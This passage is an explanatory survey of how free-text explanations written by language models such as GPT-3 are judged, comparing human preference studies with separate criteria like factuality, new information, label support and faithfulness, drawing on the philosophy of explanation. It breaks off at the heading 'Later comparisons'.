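# Judging explanations written by language models: human preference, or factual accuracy and support for the answer

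## Model-written explanations and the standards for judging them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a reason for an answer about as easily as the answer itself. Such a reason, written in one or more sentences of ordinary language, is called a *free-text explanation* or, in some papers, a *rationale*. Developers read these explanations to find faults in a system, and users read them to decide whether to believe it. Both uses require good explanations, but researchers have measured quality in several ways that do not always agree.

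*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, separates free-text explanations from highlights, which only mark words in the input, and from structured explanations, which must follow a set form such as a chain of facts. In one of its examples, a sentence about a white race dog running on a track conflicts with a sentence that has the dog running around his yard. A highlight can only mark "track" and "yard", but the free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", adds a fact that appears in neither sentence. Free text is valuable for commonsense questions because they often depend on such facts, but it is also harder to check, since a freely written sentence can be false or irrelevant in ways that a marked word cannot.

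### Explaining a given answer and explaining one's own

The *label* is the answer being explained, and the *gold label* is the answer that a dataset records as correct. A researcher can give the model the gold label and ask why it is right, or have the model answer first and then justify its answer.

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave the gold label to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, and asked it only for the explanation. They did this because they had found in pilot studies that it was hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. Other researchers avoid this problem by keeping only the questions the model answered correctly, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this may make the explanations look better than they are.

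In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained one model on gold labels and then had it explain whatever label its own classifier predicted, right or wrong. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) call an explanation "rationalization" if the model writes it after being given an answer, and "reasoning" if the model writes it from the question and the options alone, before an answer is chosen.

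A study's set-up limits what it can show. If the model receives the gold label, its explanation shows whether it can make a good case for a correct answer, but not why it would have chosen that answer or whether it would have chosen it at all. Chatbot users, however, usually read a defence of the model's own answer, with no gold label to compare it with.

### The two tasks and their explanation sets

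Much of the research on free-text explanations uses two tasks, and human-written explanations exist for both.

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (*entailment*), conflicts with it (*contradiction*), or does neither (*neutral*). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the standard dataset, SNLI, from photo captions and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Online workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a definitely true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a definitely false one. The dataset contains about 570,000 sentence pairs.

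For roughly a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people chose a label, and the gold label is the one that at least three of the five people picked. The majority can be narrow. For example, one premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and its hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three people called the pair neutral, one called it entailment and one called it contradiction, so the gold label is "neutral". An explanation of that label therefore has to justify an answer that two of the five people did not choose.

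Camburu and colleagues added explanations to SNLI to create e-SNLI. Workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk saw both sentences and the label, marked the words that mattered, and then used some of those words to write an explanation of about a sentence. The researchers asked them to explain the non-obvious part of the inference in a way that made sense on its own. Workers were to write "Anyone can knit, not just women," for instance, rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women." The researchers also listed uninformative templates, such as the whole premise followed by "implies" and the whole hypothesis. They found that 11% of the explanations came close to one of these and collected replacements. Work on explanations therefore had a rule against restating the question years before anyone asked raters to judge GPT-3's explanations separately on that point.

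*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge built from ConceptNet, a database that links concepts by relations such as "is located at". A worker might see "river" together with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and write a question about rivers for which only one of those three is the right answer. Each question has five options, because two more wrong ones are added, one from the database and one that the worker made up. The set has 12,247 questions. The wrong options are meant to be tempting, and Wiegreffe and colleagues report that some questions have several correct or nearly identical answers.

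Two sets of human explanations cover these questions. Rajani and colleagues collected CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) from Mechanical Turk workers, one worker per question, with automatic checks that blocked only the most obvious failures, such as explanations of fewer than four words. Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA in 2021 to improve on CoS-E. It covers the same questions and also includes reasons why the other options are wrong. For example, one question asks about the result of applying for a job, and the gold label is "being employed". The CoS-E entry reads "being employed applying for job". The ECQA entry explains that an interview follows the application and leads to employment, then adds that applying may not bring about the other options. *REV* (2022), a paper proposing an automatic score for explanations, uses both sets along with e-SNLI.

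### What each standard means

Preference and acceptability are overall judgments of an explanation. A *preference* is a person's choice of one explanation over another for the same question and answer. In a study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, raters saw the question, the gold label and both explanations, and picked the one that better explained the answer or declared a tie. They had to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed with it. Because a preference is relative, the preferred explanation may still be poor.

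*Acceptability* is a yes-or-no verdict on a single explanation. To collect these verdicts in bulk, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked raters to tick every explanation they believed adequately explained the answer. The instructions were lenient: an explanation with one adequate part counted as acceptable even if the rest was nonsense or rambling. Raters mostly decide for themselves what matters, so a tick alone can't be used to tell whether they were rewarding truth, relevance or good prose. A related term, *plausibility*, describes how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true or reflects how the model decided.

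Separate criteria divide that overall verdict into parts. One is *factuality*, or whether the statements in the explanation are true. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed raters the explanation and asked how factual it was before showing them the question and answer. The choices ran from "generally false" to "generally true", with an option for needing more information. This measures what raters believe, so an explanation that repeats a misconception passes if the rater believes it.

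An explanation offers *new information*, or novelty, if it contains facts or reasoning that the question and answer do not state. An explanation that only restates the question with the answer filled in is *vacuous*. Wiegreffe and colleagues, citing a 1991 paper by David Leake, point out that such a restatement can be valid and still be of no use to someone who wanted to know why.

*Label support* is whether an explanation gives a reason for the label it accompanies. Nobody can rate it without knowing the question and the label, as an example from Camburu and colleagues shows. If the premise is "A woman is in the park", the sentence "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A person is in the park" follows from the premise and why "There is no person in the park" contradicts it.

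Support is also different from *label leakage*, where an explanation names the label. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, illustrate the difference with a question about what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole but kept its general shape. The gold label is "full of air". The explanation "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" gives a reason without repeating the answer. An explanation can also name the answer and give a reason for it, so leakage alone does not make an explanation bad for a human reader.

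*Sufficiency* is whether the explanation contains enough information to justify the answer. Raters choose between "not enough", "enough" and "too much". (In work on highlights, the term means that the highlighted words alone are enough to predict the label.) For CommonsenseQA, only raters who had found new information judged whether it was relevant to the answer, and only those who found it relevant judged whether there was enough of it. An explanation with no new information therefore gets no support score, rather than a low one. For SNLI, Wiegreffe and colleagues always asked about support.

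Two further standards require a test, because reading the explanation alone doesn't show whether it meets them. *Human utility* is whether an explanation helps a person reach the correct answer. It is awkward to study on these tasks because most people already know the answers, such as what a cat can do instead of talking. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) lists ECQA as having no realistic application because people do not need answers to commonsense questions.

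*Faithfulness* is whether an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. A model can give an excellent reason that played no part in its choice. Some researchers study faithfulness through *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs. Simulatability concerns what the model will say, even if it is wrong, whereas human utility concerns the correct answer.

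### One question, four explanations

A question from CommonsenseQA shows how much these standards can differ. The question is "Immediately after peeing, a person's bladder is what?", with the options full, empty, filled, stretchable and collapsed, and the gold label is "empty". Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 eight worked examples with explanations they had written themselves, followed by this question and its gold label. GPT-3 wrote, "After peeing, the bladder is empty."

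The sentence is roughly true and on topic, but it is vacuous because it only turns the question into a statement. It asserts the label without giving a reason, so a rater has no support to judge as sufficient or insufficient. Some raters will accept it because it is correct and grammatical, while others will see that it explains nothing. In a head-to-head comparison, it would beat a garbled explanation and probably lose to an informative one.

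GPT-3's sentence has human utility only because it names the answer, which lets a reader who did not know it choose "empty" correctly. If the sentence had been "After peeing, the bladder is full", a reader who trusted it would have chosen "full" and been wrong. The explanation also can't be faithful to a choice GPT-3 made, because the researchers gave it the answer.

The table sets GPT-3's sentence beside three invented alternatives.

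| Explanation | True? | New information? | A reason for "empty"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After peeing, the bladder is empty." (GPT-3) | Yes | No | No, it repeats the answer |
| "The bladder's lining absorbs any leftover urine the moment the flow stops." (invented) | No | Yes | Yes, if it were true |
| "The bladder sits low in the pelvis, behind the pubic bone." (invented) | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The bladder stores urine, and its muscular wall contracts during urination to push the urine out." (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

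Each of the top three fails in a different way, which a single overall score would hide. The claim about the lining is probably the most troublesome. It sounds technical and has the form of a good explanation, so a reader who knows little anatomy could easily like it as much as the sentence about the muscular wall, and might also rate it as factual. Because it leads to the correct answer, a test of human utility on this one question would count in its favour, although the reader would be left with a false belief about bladders.

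The sentence about the muscular wall can also be criticized. An emptied bladder folds in on itself, so the sentence supports "collapsed" nearly as well as "empty". A strict rater could say that it supports the label but is not sufficient, and that a full explanation, like those in ECQA, would have to say why "collapsed" is the worse choice. A rater who sees only the question and the answer "empty" would have no reason to raise this objection.

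People often liked GPT-3's explanations, and in some comparisons preferred them to explanations that people had written for the same questions. If readers' overall approval is the right standard, those explanations were good, and so is any vacuous or false explanation that readers approve of. The alternative is to apply each criterion separately, so that an explanation must be true, support its answer and add something new, however much readers like it.

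## The arguments for human approval and for separate criteria

Most of the arguments on both sides come from philosophers of science, who were debating what makes an explanation good long before language models wrote any. The case for human approval starts from the fact that people explain things to someone. If the person who asked doesn't understand any better afterwards, the explanation seems to have failed, whatever its other merits.

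### An answer to a particular question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) worked this idea out in detail in the chapter "Empiricism and Scientific Methodology" and the one after it. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and three things determine which question someone is asking. The *topic* is the statement the person wants explained. The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives they have in mind, including the topic. The *relevance relation* is the sort of reason they want, such as a cause, a motive or a function.

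The question "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" therefore has two good answers. Someone who wants a mechanism should hear that the heart pumps it through the arteries, and someone who wants a function should hear that it brings oxygen to the tissues. The right answer also depends on which alternatives the person has in mind. Eve's offer of an apple explains why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but someone who asks why he ate it instead of refusing wants to know his motives.

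In CommonsenseQA, the five answer options form a contrast class, the set of alternatives against which an answer is explained. The sentence about the bladder's muscular wall can therefore satisfy a reader choosing between "empty" and "full" but not one choosing between "empty" and "collapsed". Asking readers is the surest way to find out which explanation they need.

The same reasoning counts against scoring a model's explanation by how closely it matches a single human-written one. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of hate speech detection, where people with different backgrounds and values may label the same post differently and give different reasons. Scoring against a single explanation makes one of those views the standard and counts the rest as mistakes.

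A fixed list of criteria might also leave out something readers care about. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that no single attribute on their list fully explained which explanations people accepted. This is consistent with readers weighing several things at once, including some the researchers never listed. But those unlisted things may not deserve a reward, since a reader could be responding to a helpful example or just to a confident tone.

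### What the reader does not decide

Van Fraassen's theory supports human approval less than it appears to, because the reader's situation determines the question but not whether an answer is good. He leaves the quality of answers for later, so he is very permissive about what counts as one. If someone asks which events led up to an electrical conductor warping, he counts "even spells cast by witches" as the relevant sort of reason.

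Van Fraassen then evaluates the answer in three ways: how likely the reason is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. He had no formula for weighing the reason's likely truth against how far it favours the topic, and he doubted it was worth trying to combine everything into a single number.

An explanation can favour an outcome while making it less probable. In his example there are a thousand possible outcomes. Before the explanation, the outcome that occurred and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. After the explanation, the outcome that occurred has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others has about 0.001, so it is slightly less probable than before but far more probable than any alternative. "Label support" could mean that the explanation makes the answer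 more likely, in which case a rater would mark this one down, or that it picks the answer out from the other options, in which case a rater would mark it up.

Asking people to compare explanations can also expose a flaw in one that looks sound on its own. Suppose a university admits women at a lower rate than men, and someone offers "Janet is a woman" as the reason it rejected Janet. Within each department, however, men and women have about the same chance of admission, and women more often apply to the departments that admit fewer people. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex adds nothing to the explanation. A rater who saw only "Janet is a woman" might call it true, new and relevant, but would have a better chance of noticing the problem if "Janet applied to history" appeared beside it.

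The theory has a weakness as an argument against approval. Van Fraassen judges likely truth by the background knowledge accepted in the context, which depends on who is asking and who is listening. Among people who believe in witchcraft, the spell might pass this test. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he puts so few limits on relevance that almost anything could explain almost anything. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that they misunderstand the role of context in the theory.

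In practice, judging whether a model-written explanation is likely to be true requires choosing whose background knowledge to use. Using the rater's would make likely truth depend on what the rater already believes. Using the best knowledge available seems better. The reader would still decide what the question is, but would no longer have the final say on whether the reason given is true. This is compatible with questions depending on context, and by van Fraassen's own definition, an answer is true only if the reason it gives is true.

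### Whether a false explanation explains anything

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) made truth a condition of any sound explanation. It models an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes what happened. The premises must include at least one general law and normally also state the particular circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, this and related work had an extraordinary influence on the later debate.

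One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the glass expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms too, and it rises because it expands much more than glass does. Anyone who knew these facts and laws beforehand could have predicted the drop.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The conclusion must follow from the premises, and the premises must include a general law that the argument needs, be testable in principle, and be true. The requirement that the conclusion follow is a strict version of label support, and the requirement of truth corresponds to factuality.

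They considered a weaker rule, under which the available evidence need only strongly support the premises. They rejected it because an account would then be a correct explanation only until someone found contrary evidence. They thought it more sensible to say that the account had never been correct. Readers' approval has the same defect, since it can change whenever readers learn more, even if the explanation and the world stay the same.

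An obvious reply is that people often use simplified explanations. Van Fraassen points out that physiologists can ignore relativity in their mechanical calculations, and he requires only that a theory fit what people can observe, which is a weaker demand than truth. But he thinks a theory must meet that demand before it can explain anything, so he would not accept one that conflicts with the observed facts. He and his opponents disagree about how to regard atoms, but they would all reject the claim that the bladder's lining absorbs leftover urine the moment the flow stops.

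A better objection is that almost no everyday explanation includes enough information for the conclusion to follow from it. Hempel and Oppenheim accept that people leave out things a listener could fill in, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared "because" someone put it into hot tea. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" leaves out much more, and nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. How much a writer can safely omit depends on what the reader already knows. Sufficiency therefore depends partly on the reader, unlike truth, and a single verdict of approval mixes the two.

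### The feeling of understanding

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that finding an explanation satisfying is not a reliable sign that it is true, which weakens the case for using approval as a standard. He cites historical figures who were sure of wrong explanations. Galen explained melancholy by black bile, Ptolemy thought the changing length of the day showed that the earth lay in the middle of the universe, and the alchemist Paracelsus boasted of a universal medicine. Each presumably had the same sense of understanding that a correct explanation gives.

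Trout attributes much of this feeling to two biases, one of which is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people chose which of two causes of death was more frequent and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

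The other is hindsight. Before Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% of them showed this bias.

This matters for studies of model-written explanations because a loose connection between the reason and the answer may seem stronger to a rater who has already seen the gold label than to someone still choosing among five options. Trout suggests demonstrating the effect by telling a colleague that psychologists found people more likely to help when more bystanders are present. The real finding was the opposite, but the colleague will probably find the false one obvious and explain why it had to be true.

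Trout's evidence supports his conclusion only indirectly. The people in the 1977 experiment were answering factual questions, and he extends the result to explanations by arguing that there is no reason to expect a difference. Their confidence was somewhat informative, since those who gave longer odds were right more often, though far less often than they claimed. Good explanations have also felt satisfying. Darwin called natural selection a satisfactory explanation, and he was right. Trout mentions that in 1998 Gopnik likened the satisfaction of an explanation to orgasm. The comparison could support either side, since a pleasure can draw people towards something useful but can also occur without it.

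The philosopher Henk de Regt accused Trout of treating understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, a reply published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, calls this a fundamental misreading. Trout's text supports a moderate view, in which the feeling of understanding is a valid sign of understanding when the explanation behind it is accurate. So approval has some value as evidence, especially when it comes from people who know the subject. But accuracy still needs a separate check, and expertise alone may not provide one. Trout cites overconfidence among physicists, economists and demographers in their own fields.

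### Valid and useless

An explanation can be true and support the answer without being very useful. David Leake distinguished valid explanations from useful ones in 1991, and GPT-3's "After peeing, the bladder is empty" illustrates the difference. If someone asks why a particular man's bladder is empty, the answer follows from GPT-3's sentence, treated as a general law, and the fact that the man has just urinated. The sentence is testable and roughly true, so the argument arguably meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, but the person who asked learns almost nothing from it.

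Probability doesn't rule out a reason that only restates the answer, because assuming that reason makes the answer certain. A pure restatement therefore gets the highest possible score on van Fraassen's measure of favouring. Only his relevance relation excludes it, because someone who asks why wants a cause, a motive or a function, and a restatement is none of these.

This is the strongest reason to have a separate criterion for new information, but whether information is new depends on the reader. A urologist already knows facts that would be new to a child. Comparing the explanation only with the question and answer avoids this problem, but then a fact counts as new even if every reader already knows it.

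### How objective the criteria are

Separate criteria are not as objective an alternative to taste as their supporters sometimes claim. Somebody has to decide whether a statement is true, using their own beliefs, a reference work or another model, and any of these can be wrong or incomplete. Deciding whether a statement supports a label takes background knowledge that the explanation usually omits. Raters often disagree about both judgments, as they do about preferences.

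The problem is worse when the raters lack expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical terms can make a medical explanation convincing to a layperson, while a doctor may spot flawed reasoning or invented content. A panel of laypeople could therefore agree perfectly on whether the explanation is factual and still be wrong.

A factuality rating differs from a preference because it can be wrong. If ten raters say that the bladder's lining absorbs leftover urine, an anatomy textbook can show that they are mistaken, but it can't show that they are mistaken about liking the explanation. A separate criterion may be as noisy as approval, but it gives researchers something to check the ratings against and shows them which part of an explanation to fix.

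### Support for a wrong answer

Label support is a virtue only if the label is right. In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true. "Why is the bladder full after peeing?" has a false presupposition, so the right response is to say that the bladder isn't full, which van Fraassen calls a correction. A model that supplies an excellent reason instead misleads the reader, and a better reason does more harm. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

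Checking the facts would not solve this, because ordinary support is much looser than proof. A valid proof of a wrong answer would have to contain a falsehood, since true premises can't lead by valid steps to a false conclusion. But "The kidneys produce urine continuously" is true, and it counts a little in favour of "full". An explanation built from such statements could pass a fact-check, add new information and still lead the reader to the wrong option.

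When researchers give the model the gold label, they can treat strong support as a merit because the answer is taken to be correct. When a chatbot explains its own answer, which may be wrong, a high support score shows only that the explanation fits the answer. A clear argument for a wrong answer can still help someone looking for errors, since it may expose the false premise. But a reader who just wants the answer may be safer with an explanation whose weakness is easy to see.

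### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a third standard, *actionability*, which is whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Evaluators would then measure how well the doctor decides rather than whether the doctor likes the text.

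Some writers argue that an explanation must first be faithful, because nobody can safely act on one that misstates why the model gave its answer. They add that faithfulness isn't enough, because a faithful account of a model's workings may be too technical for the people who need it.

The precondition is hard to apply. A common test of faithfulness removes the words that an explanation calls important and checks whether the model's answer changes. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It can also keep predicting a text's sentiment when every word that carries sentiment is gone. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore conclude that existing tests of this kind don't suit models' explanations of their own answers. If they are right, developers have no dependable way to show that an explanation meets the precondition.

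The proposal by Herrewijnen and colleagues also contains a tension, because it requires explanations to be faithful but wants people to treat them as arguments to examine critically, rather than as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. A doctor who uses an explanation in this way needs to know whether the evidence is real and whether it bears on the diagnosis, which are questions of factuality and support. Whether the evidence played any part in the model's own choice hardly matters to the doctor. Faithfulness matters far more to an engineer looking for a fault, or to a person contesting an automated decision, since both need the actual reason. Making faithfulness a precondition therefore seems right for them but unnecessary for the doctor.

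Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring actionability by comparing people's decisions with and without explanations. Researchers would record accuracy, time and workload, and whether people's confidence matched how often they were right. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they have not built or tested what they propose.

Such experiments could also detect false explanations that lead to correct answers, like the claim about the bladder's lining, but only if the researchers asked another question that depended on the same belief, such as where the last of the urine goes.

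## Studies that ask people which explanation they prefer

The claim that people often prefer a language model's explanations to human ones goes back to a 2021 experiment by Wiegreffe and colleagues. They asked crowdworkers to choose between GPT-3's explanations and those that other crowdworkers had written for the datasets CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. The crowdworkers did often prefer GPT-3's explanations, but how often depended heavily on the human explanations in the comparison and on the examples in GPT-3's prompt.

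### How the comparison worked

Each comparison used 250 randomly chosen test items. The model was GPT-3 Davinci, which has about 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had not trained this version to follow instructions, so the researchers showed it what they wanted by putting 8 to 24 worked examples in each prompt, each with a question, its gold label and an explanation. The prompt ended with a new question and its gold label, and GPT-3 continued the text with an explanation. The researchers took one explanation per item and didn't pick the best of several.

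Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair, for a total of 750 votes per comparison. They had passed a qualifying exam, earned about $15 an hour and typically spent half a minute on a pair. For CommonsenseQA, they saw the question and the gold label but not the wrong options. They were instructed to ignore minor grammar and spelling mistakes.

Workers could choose one explanation, call the two equally good, or call them equally bad. The published tables merge the last two into a single "tie" column, so readers cannot tell whether tied explanations were good or bad.

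The instructions also included worked examples that taught the raters what to look for. One asked where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale, with the answer "house". The researchers marked "A house has lanterns" as the worse explanation because it ignores the words "not for sale". In another example, they reasonably described "webmath is designed to help you solve", a real CoS-E entry, as nonsensical. The votes therefore don't show what raters would have preferred without guidance, because the researchers had already steered them towards explanations that deal with the whole question and had shown them a bad one from a set they were about to judge.

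### What the raters chose

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the comparison with two kinds of prompt. One used example explanations from the crowdworkers who had written the dataset, and the other replaced these with explanations the researchers had carefully written themselves.

| Human explanations | Examples in GPT-3's prompt | Preferred GPT-3 | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd-written | 44.8% | 34.9% | 20.3% |
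| ECQA | Crowd-written | 34.4% | 12.9% | 52.7% |
| e-SNLI | Crowd-written | 24.8% | 11.6% | 63.6% |
| CoS-E | Researcher-written | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | Researcher-written | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | Researcher-written | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% |

When GPT-3 was prompted with crowd-written examples, raters preferred its explanations to those in only one dataset, CoS-E. They preferred the e-SNLI explanations to GPT-3's by more than two to one. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that, in concurrent work, Marasović and others similarly found that crowdworkers judged GPT-3's explanations less plausible than those in the datasets.

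When GPT-3 was prompted with researcher-written examples, raters strongly preferred its explanations to those in CoS-E, chose them about equally often as those in ECQA, and still preferred those in e-SNLI. GPT-3's lead over ECQA was about nine votes out of 750, too small to count as a win, especially since raters often disagreed about the same pair. The claim that people "often prefer" GPT-3's explanations therefore has clear support against only one of the three sets of human explanations.

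The paper also reports that, with researcher-written examples, GPT-3's explanation was at least as good as the human one more than half the time on all three sets. This counts every tie in GPT-3's favour, and the figure for e-SNLI is only 50.4%. If ties count in the human's favour instead, the human explanation was at least as good 54.2% of the time for ECQA and 59.3% for e-SNLI. Raters may have thought the two explanations in some tied pairs were equally bad.

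One of the paper's examples shows that raters can prefer a GPT-3 explanation that says very little. For the question about the result of applying for a job, GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three raters preferred this to the garbled CoS-E entry, and two also preferred it to the ECQA explanation, which at least mentions the interview. GPT-3's sentence restates the question with the answer filled in, then adds a remark that gives no reason for the answer.

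The raters may have passed over the ECQA entry because it ends by ruling out "the other options", which they couldn't see. Hiding the alternatives makes this part of an ECQA explanation look pointless. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the comparison slightly against ECQA. The margin was nine votes, so even a slight bias could have decided which side won.

### The effect of better examples

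In raters' judgment, GPT-3 wrote better explanations when its prompt contained better examples to imitate. In direct comparisons for CoS-E, raters preferred the explanations prompted with researcher-written examples 79.6% of the time and those prompted with crowd-written examples 6.9% of the time. The split was 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI, which had many more ties.

When GPT-3's prompt contained CoS-E explanations, it copied the crowdworkers' faults, including the misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys". Sun and colleagues found that sentence attached to 119 of the 1,221 questions in CoS-E's development set, although it seemed valid for only one. They suspect workers used it as a default placeholder.

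The researchers' own explanations differed in quality from those in e-SNLI. In one SNLI item, a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane, and the hypothesis is that the person is training the horse for a competition. The e-SNLI explanation is only that "the person is not necessarily training his horse". The researchers wrote that the jump could be part of a training routine but could also be for pleasure.

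The better results for GPT-3 come from comparing crowdworkers with a model that had language researchers' writing to imitate, so they don't show that the model explains things better than people do. A harder test would have compared GPT-3's explanations with the researchers' own. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose crowd-written explanations as a reasonable upper bound on what a model trained on those explanations could produce. That baseline is sensible for a developer deciding whether to train a model on such a dataset or simply prompt one, but it is a low one for deciding whether an explanation is good.

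### How weak the human explanations could be

CoS-E was an especially low baseline. Sun and colleagues sorted all 1,221 explanations in its development set by whether they gave background knowledge useful for answering the question, and by whether they leaked the answer. One researcher did the sorting, and three others checked a sample of 100. They found that 88.45% of the explanations added no background knowledge. About half of these named the answer, as in "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book. The rest gave neither background knowledge nor the answer. For a question about why someone would like a large house, the whole explanation was "This word is most relevant". *REV* also describes many CoS-E explanations as noisy or uninformative.

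Sun and colleagues then tested whether people would prefer these explanations to empty ones. To build an empty explanation, they turned the question into a statement and replaced the question word with the correct answer. "Where can a human find clothes that aren't pants?" became "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." For ECQA, they added a second sentence that said the other options were wrong without giving a reason, so the empty explanation had the same structure as the real one.

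Raters saw 100 pairs of explanations for each dataset and chose the one they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge, such as a child or a foreigner. They could also answer "neither" or "either is fine". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For CoS-E, raters rejected both explanations in 92% of pairs, preferred the empty one in 5%, and preferred the crowdworker's in 3%. The paper calls this a slight preference for the empty explanations, but the difference is two pairs out of 100.

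The "neither" option makes this design more informative than an ordinary head-to-head comparison. If raters had been forced to choose, they could have produced what looked like a real preference for one useless text over another. GPT-3's win over CoS-E doesn't by itself show that raters thought its explanations were good. Raters in that comparison could say that both explanations were equally bad, but a bad GPT-3 explanation would still get the vote if the CoS-E one was worse.

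ECQA did much better. Raters preferred its explanation in 73% of pairs, rejected both in 14%, and in 9% preferred the empty one, which the researchers had built to contain no reasons. These raters could see the wrong options, so they could appreciate the part of the ECQA explanation that rules them out. Sun and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes chose the empty explanation because some ECQA entries lack enough background knowledge, or because people sometimes choose the simpler explanation even when it is empty. In either case, a preference would be hard to interpret without reading the texts.

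### Judgments that depend on the neighbouring text

Even when a question seems to be about one explanation alone, raters' answers can depend on which other explanation they see with it. In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues showed raters two explanations of the same answer and asked which provided background knowledge. Raters could also choose "both" or "neither". The study first paired CoS-E explanations with ECQA ones for 120 questions. Later, it used the same questions to pair each human explanation with one written by T5, an older language model that the researchers had trained on the same dataset.

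Raters judged the same human-written explanations differently depending on which explanations appeared beside them. They judged that 30% of CoS-E explanations contained background knowledge when shown beside ECQA's, and about 46% when shown beside T5's. For ECQA explanations, the share fell from about 86% beside CoS-E's to about 63% beside those of a T5 model trained on ECQA.

Different workers may have taken part in the two rounds, which could account for some of the change. But raters considered explanations one at a time when judging whether they leaked the answer, and those figures changed by only 6 to 8 percentage points between rounds, compared with 16 for CoS-E and 23 for ECQA on background knowledge. This suggests that the explanation shown alongside influenced raters' judgements. If so, a high share of votes for GPT-3 when shown beside CoS-E doesn't establish how readers would judge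 GPT-3's explanation alone.

T5's explanations did not beat the crowdworkers' in these comparisons. In 43% of ECQA cases, raters said that only the human explanation provided background knowledge, compared with 23% for only T5's. GPT-3's better results therefore did not hold for model-written explanations in general in the early 2020s.

### An answer the rater has to accept

Wiegreffe and colleagues had a sound reason for telling raters to accept the gold label, but the instruction changed the rater's task. One CommonsenseQA question asks what people sometimes do when they find a good deal, and the gold label is "fight each other". The researchers wrote an explanation for a prompt, pointing out that sales can offer scarce goods and that shoppers may quarrel over them. A rater who has to pretend that the answer is right should reward this explanation as resourceful, while a reader free to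 doubt the answer might find it a strained defence of an odd claim.

Raters also already had the answer, so their votes can't show whether GPT-3's explanation would have led them to the right option, or whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked GPT-3 to answer the questions itself, it was right on 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA items and 46% of the SNLI items. About half the explanations in the comparison therefore supported a supplied answer that GPT-3 would not have given.

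Other researchers can easily leave out these conditions when they cite the result. *PINTO* (2022), which proposes a method for answering questions with the help of generated explanations, cites the experiment as showing that model-written explanations are "often preferable" to human ones. It uses this to justify having a language model write an explanation for every answer option without knowing which is correct. On a five-option question, four of those explanations defend a wrong answer, but people in the experiment compared only explanations of the gold label. *PINTO* has to assume separately that a model will find accurate knowledge only when the option it is defending is correct.

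Nor do the votes establish that the preferred explanation is true, since raters had no reference work and no instruction to check anything.

### Later comparisons

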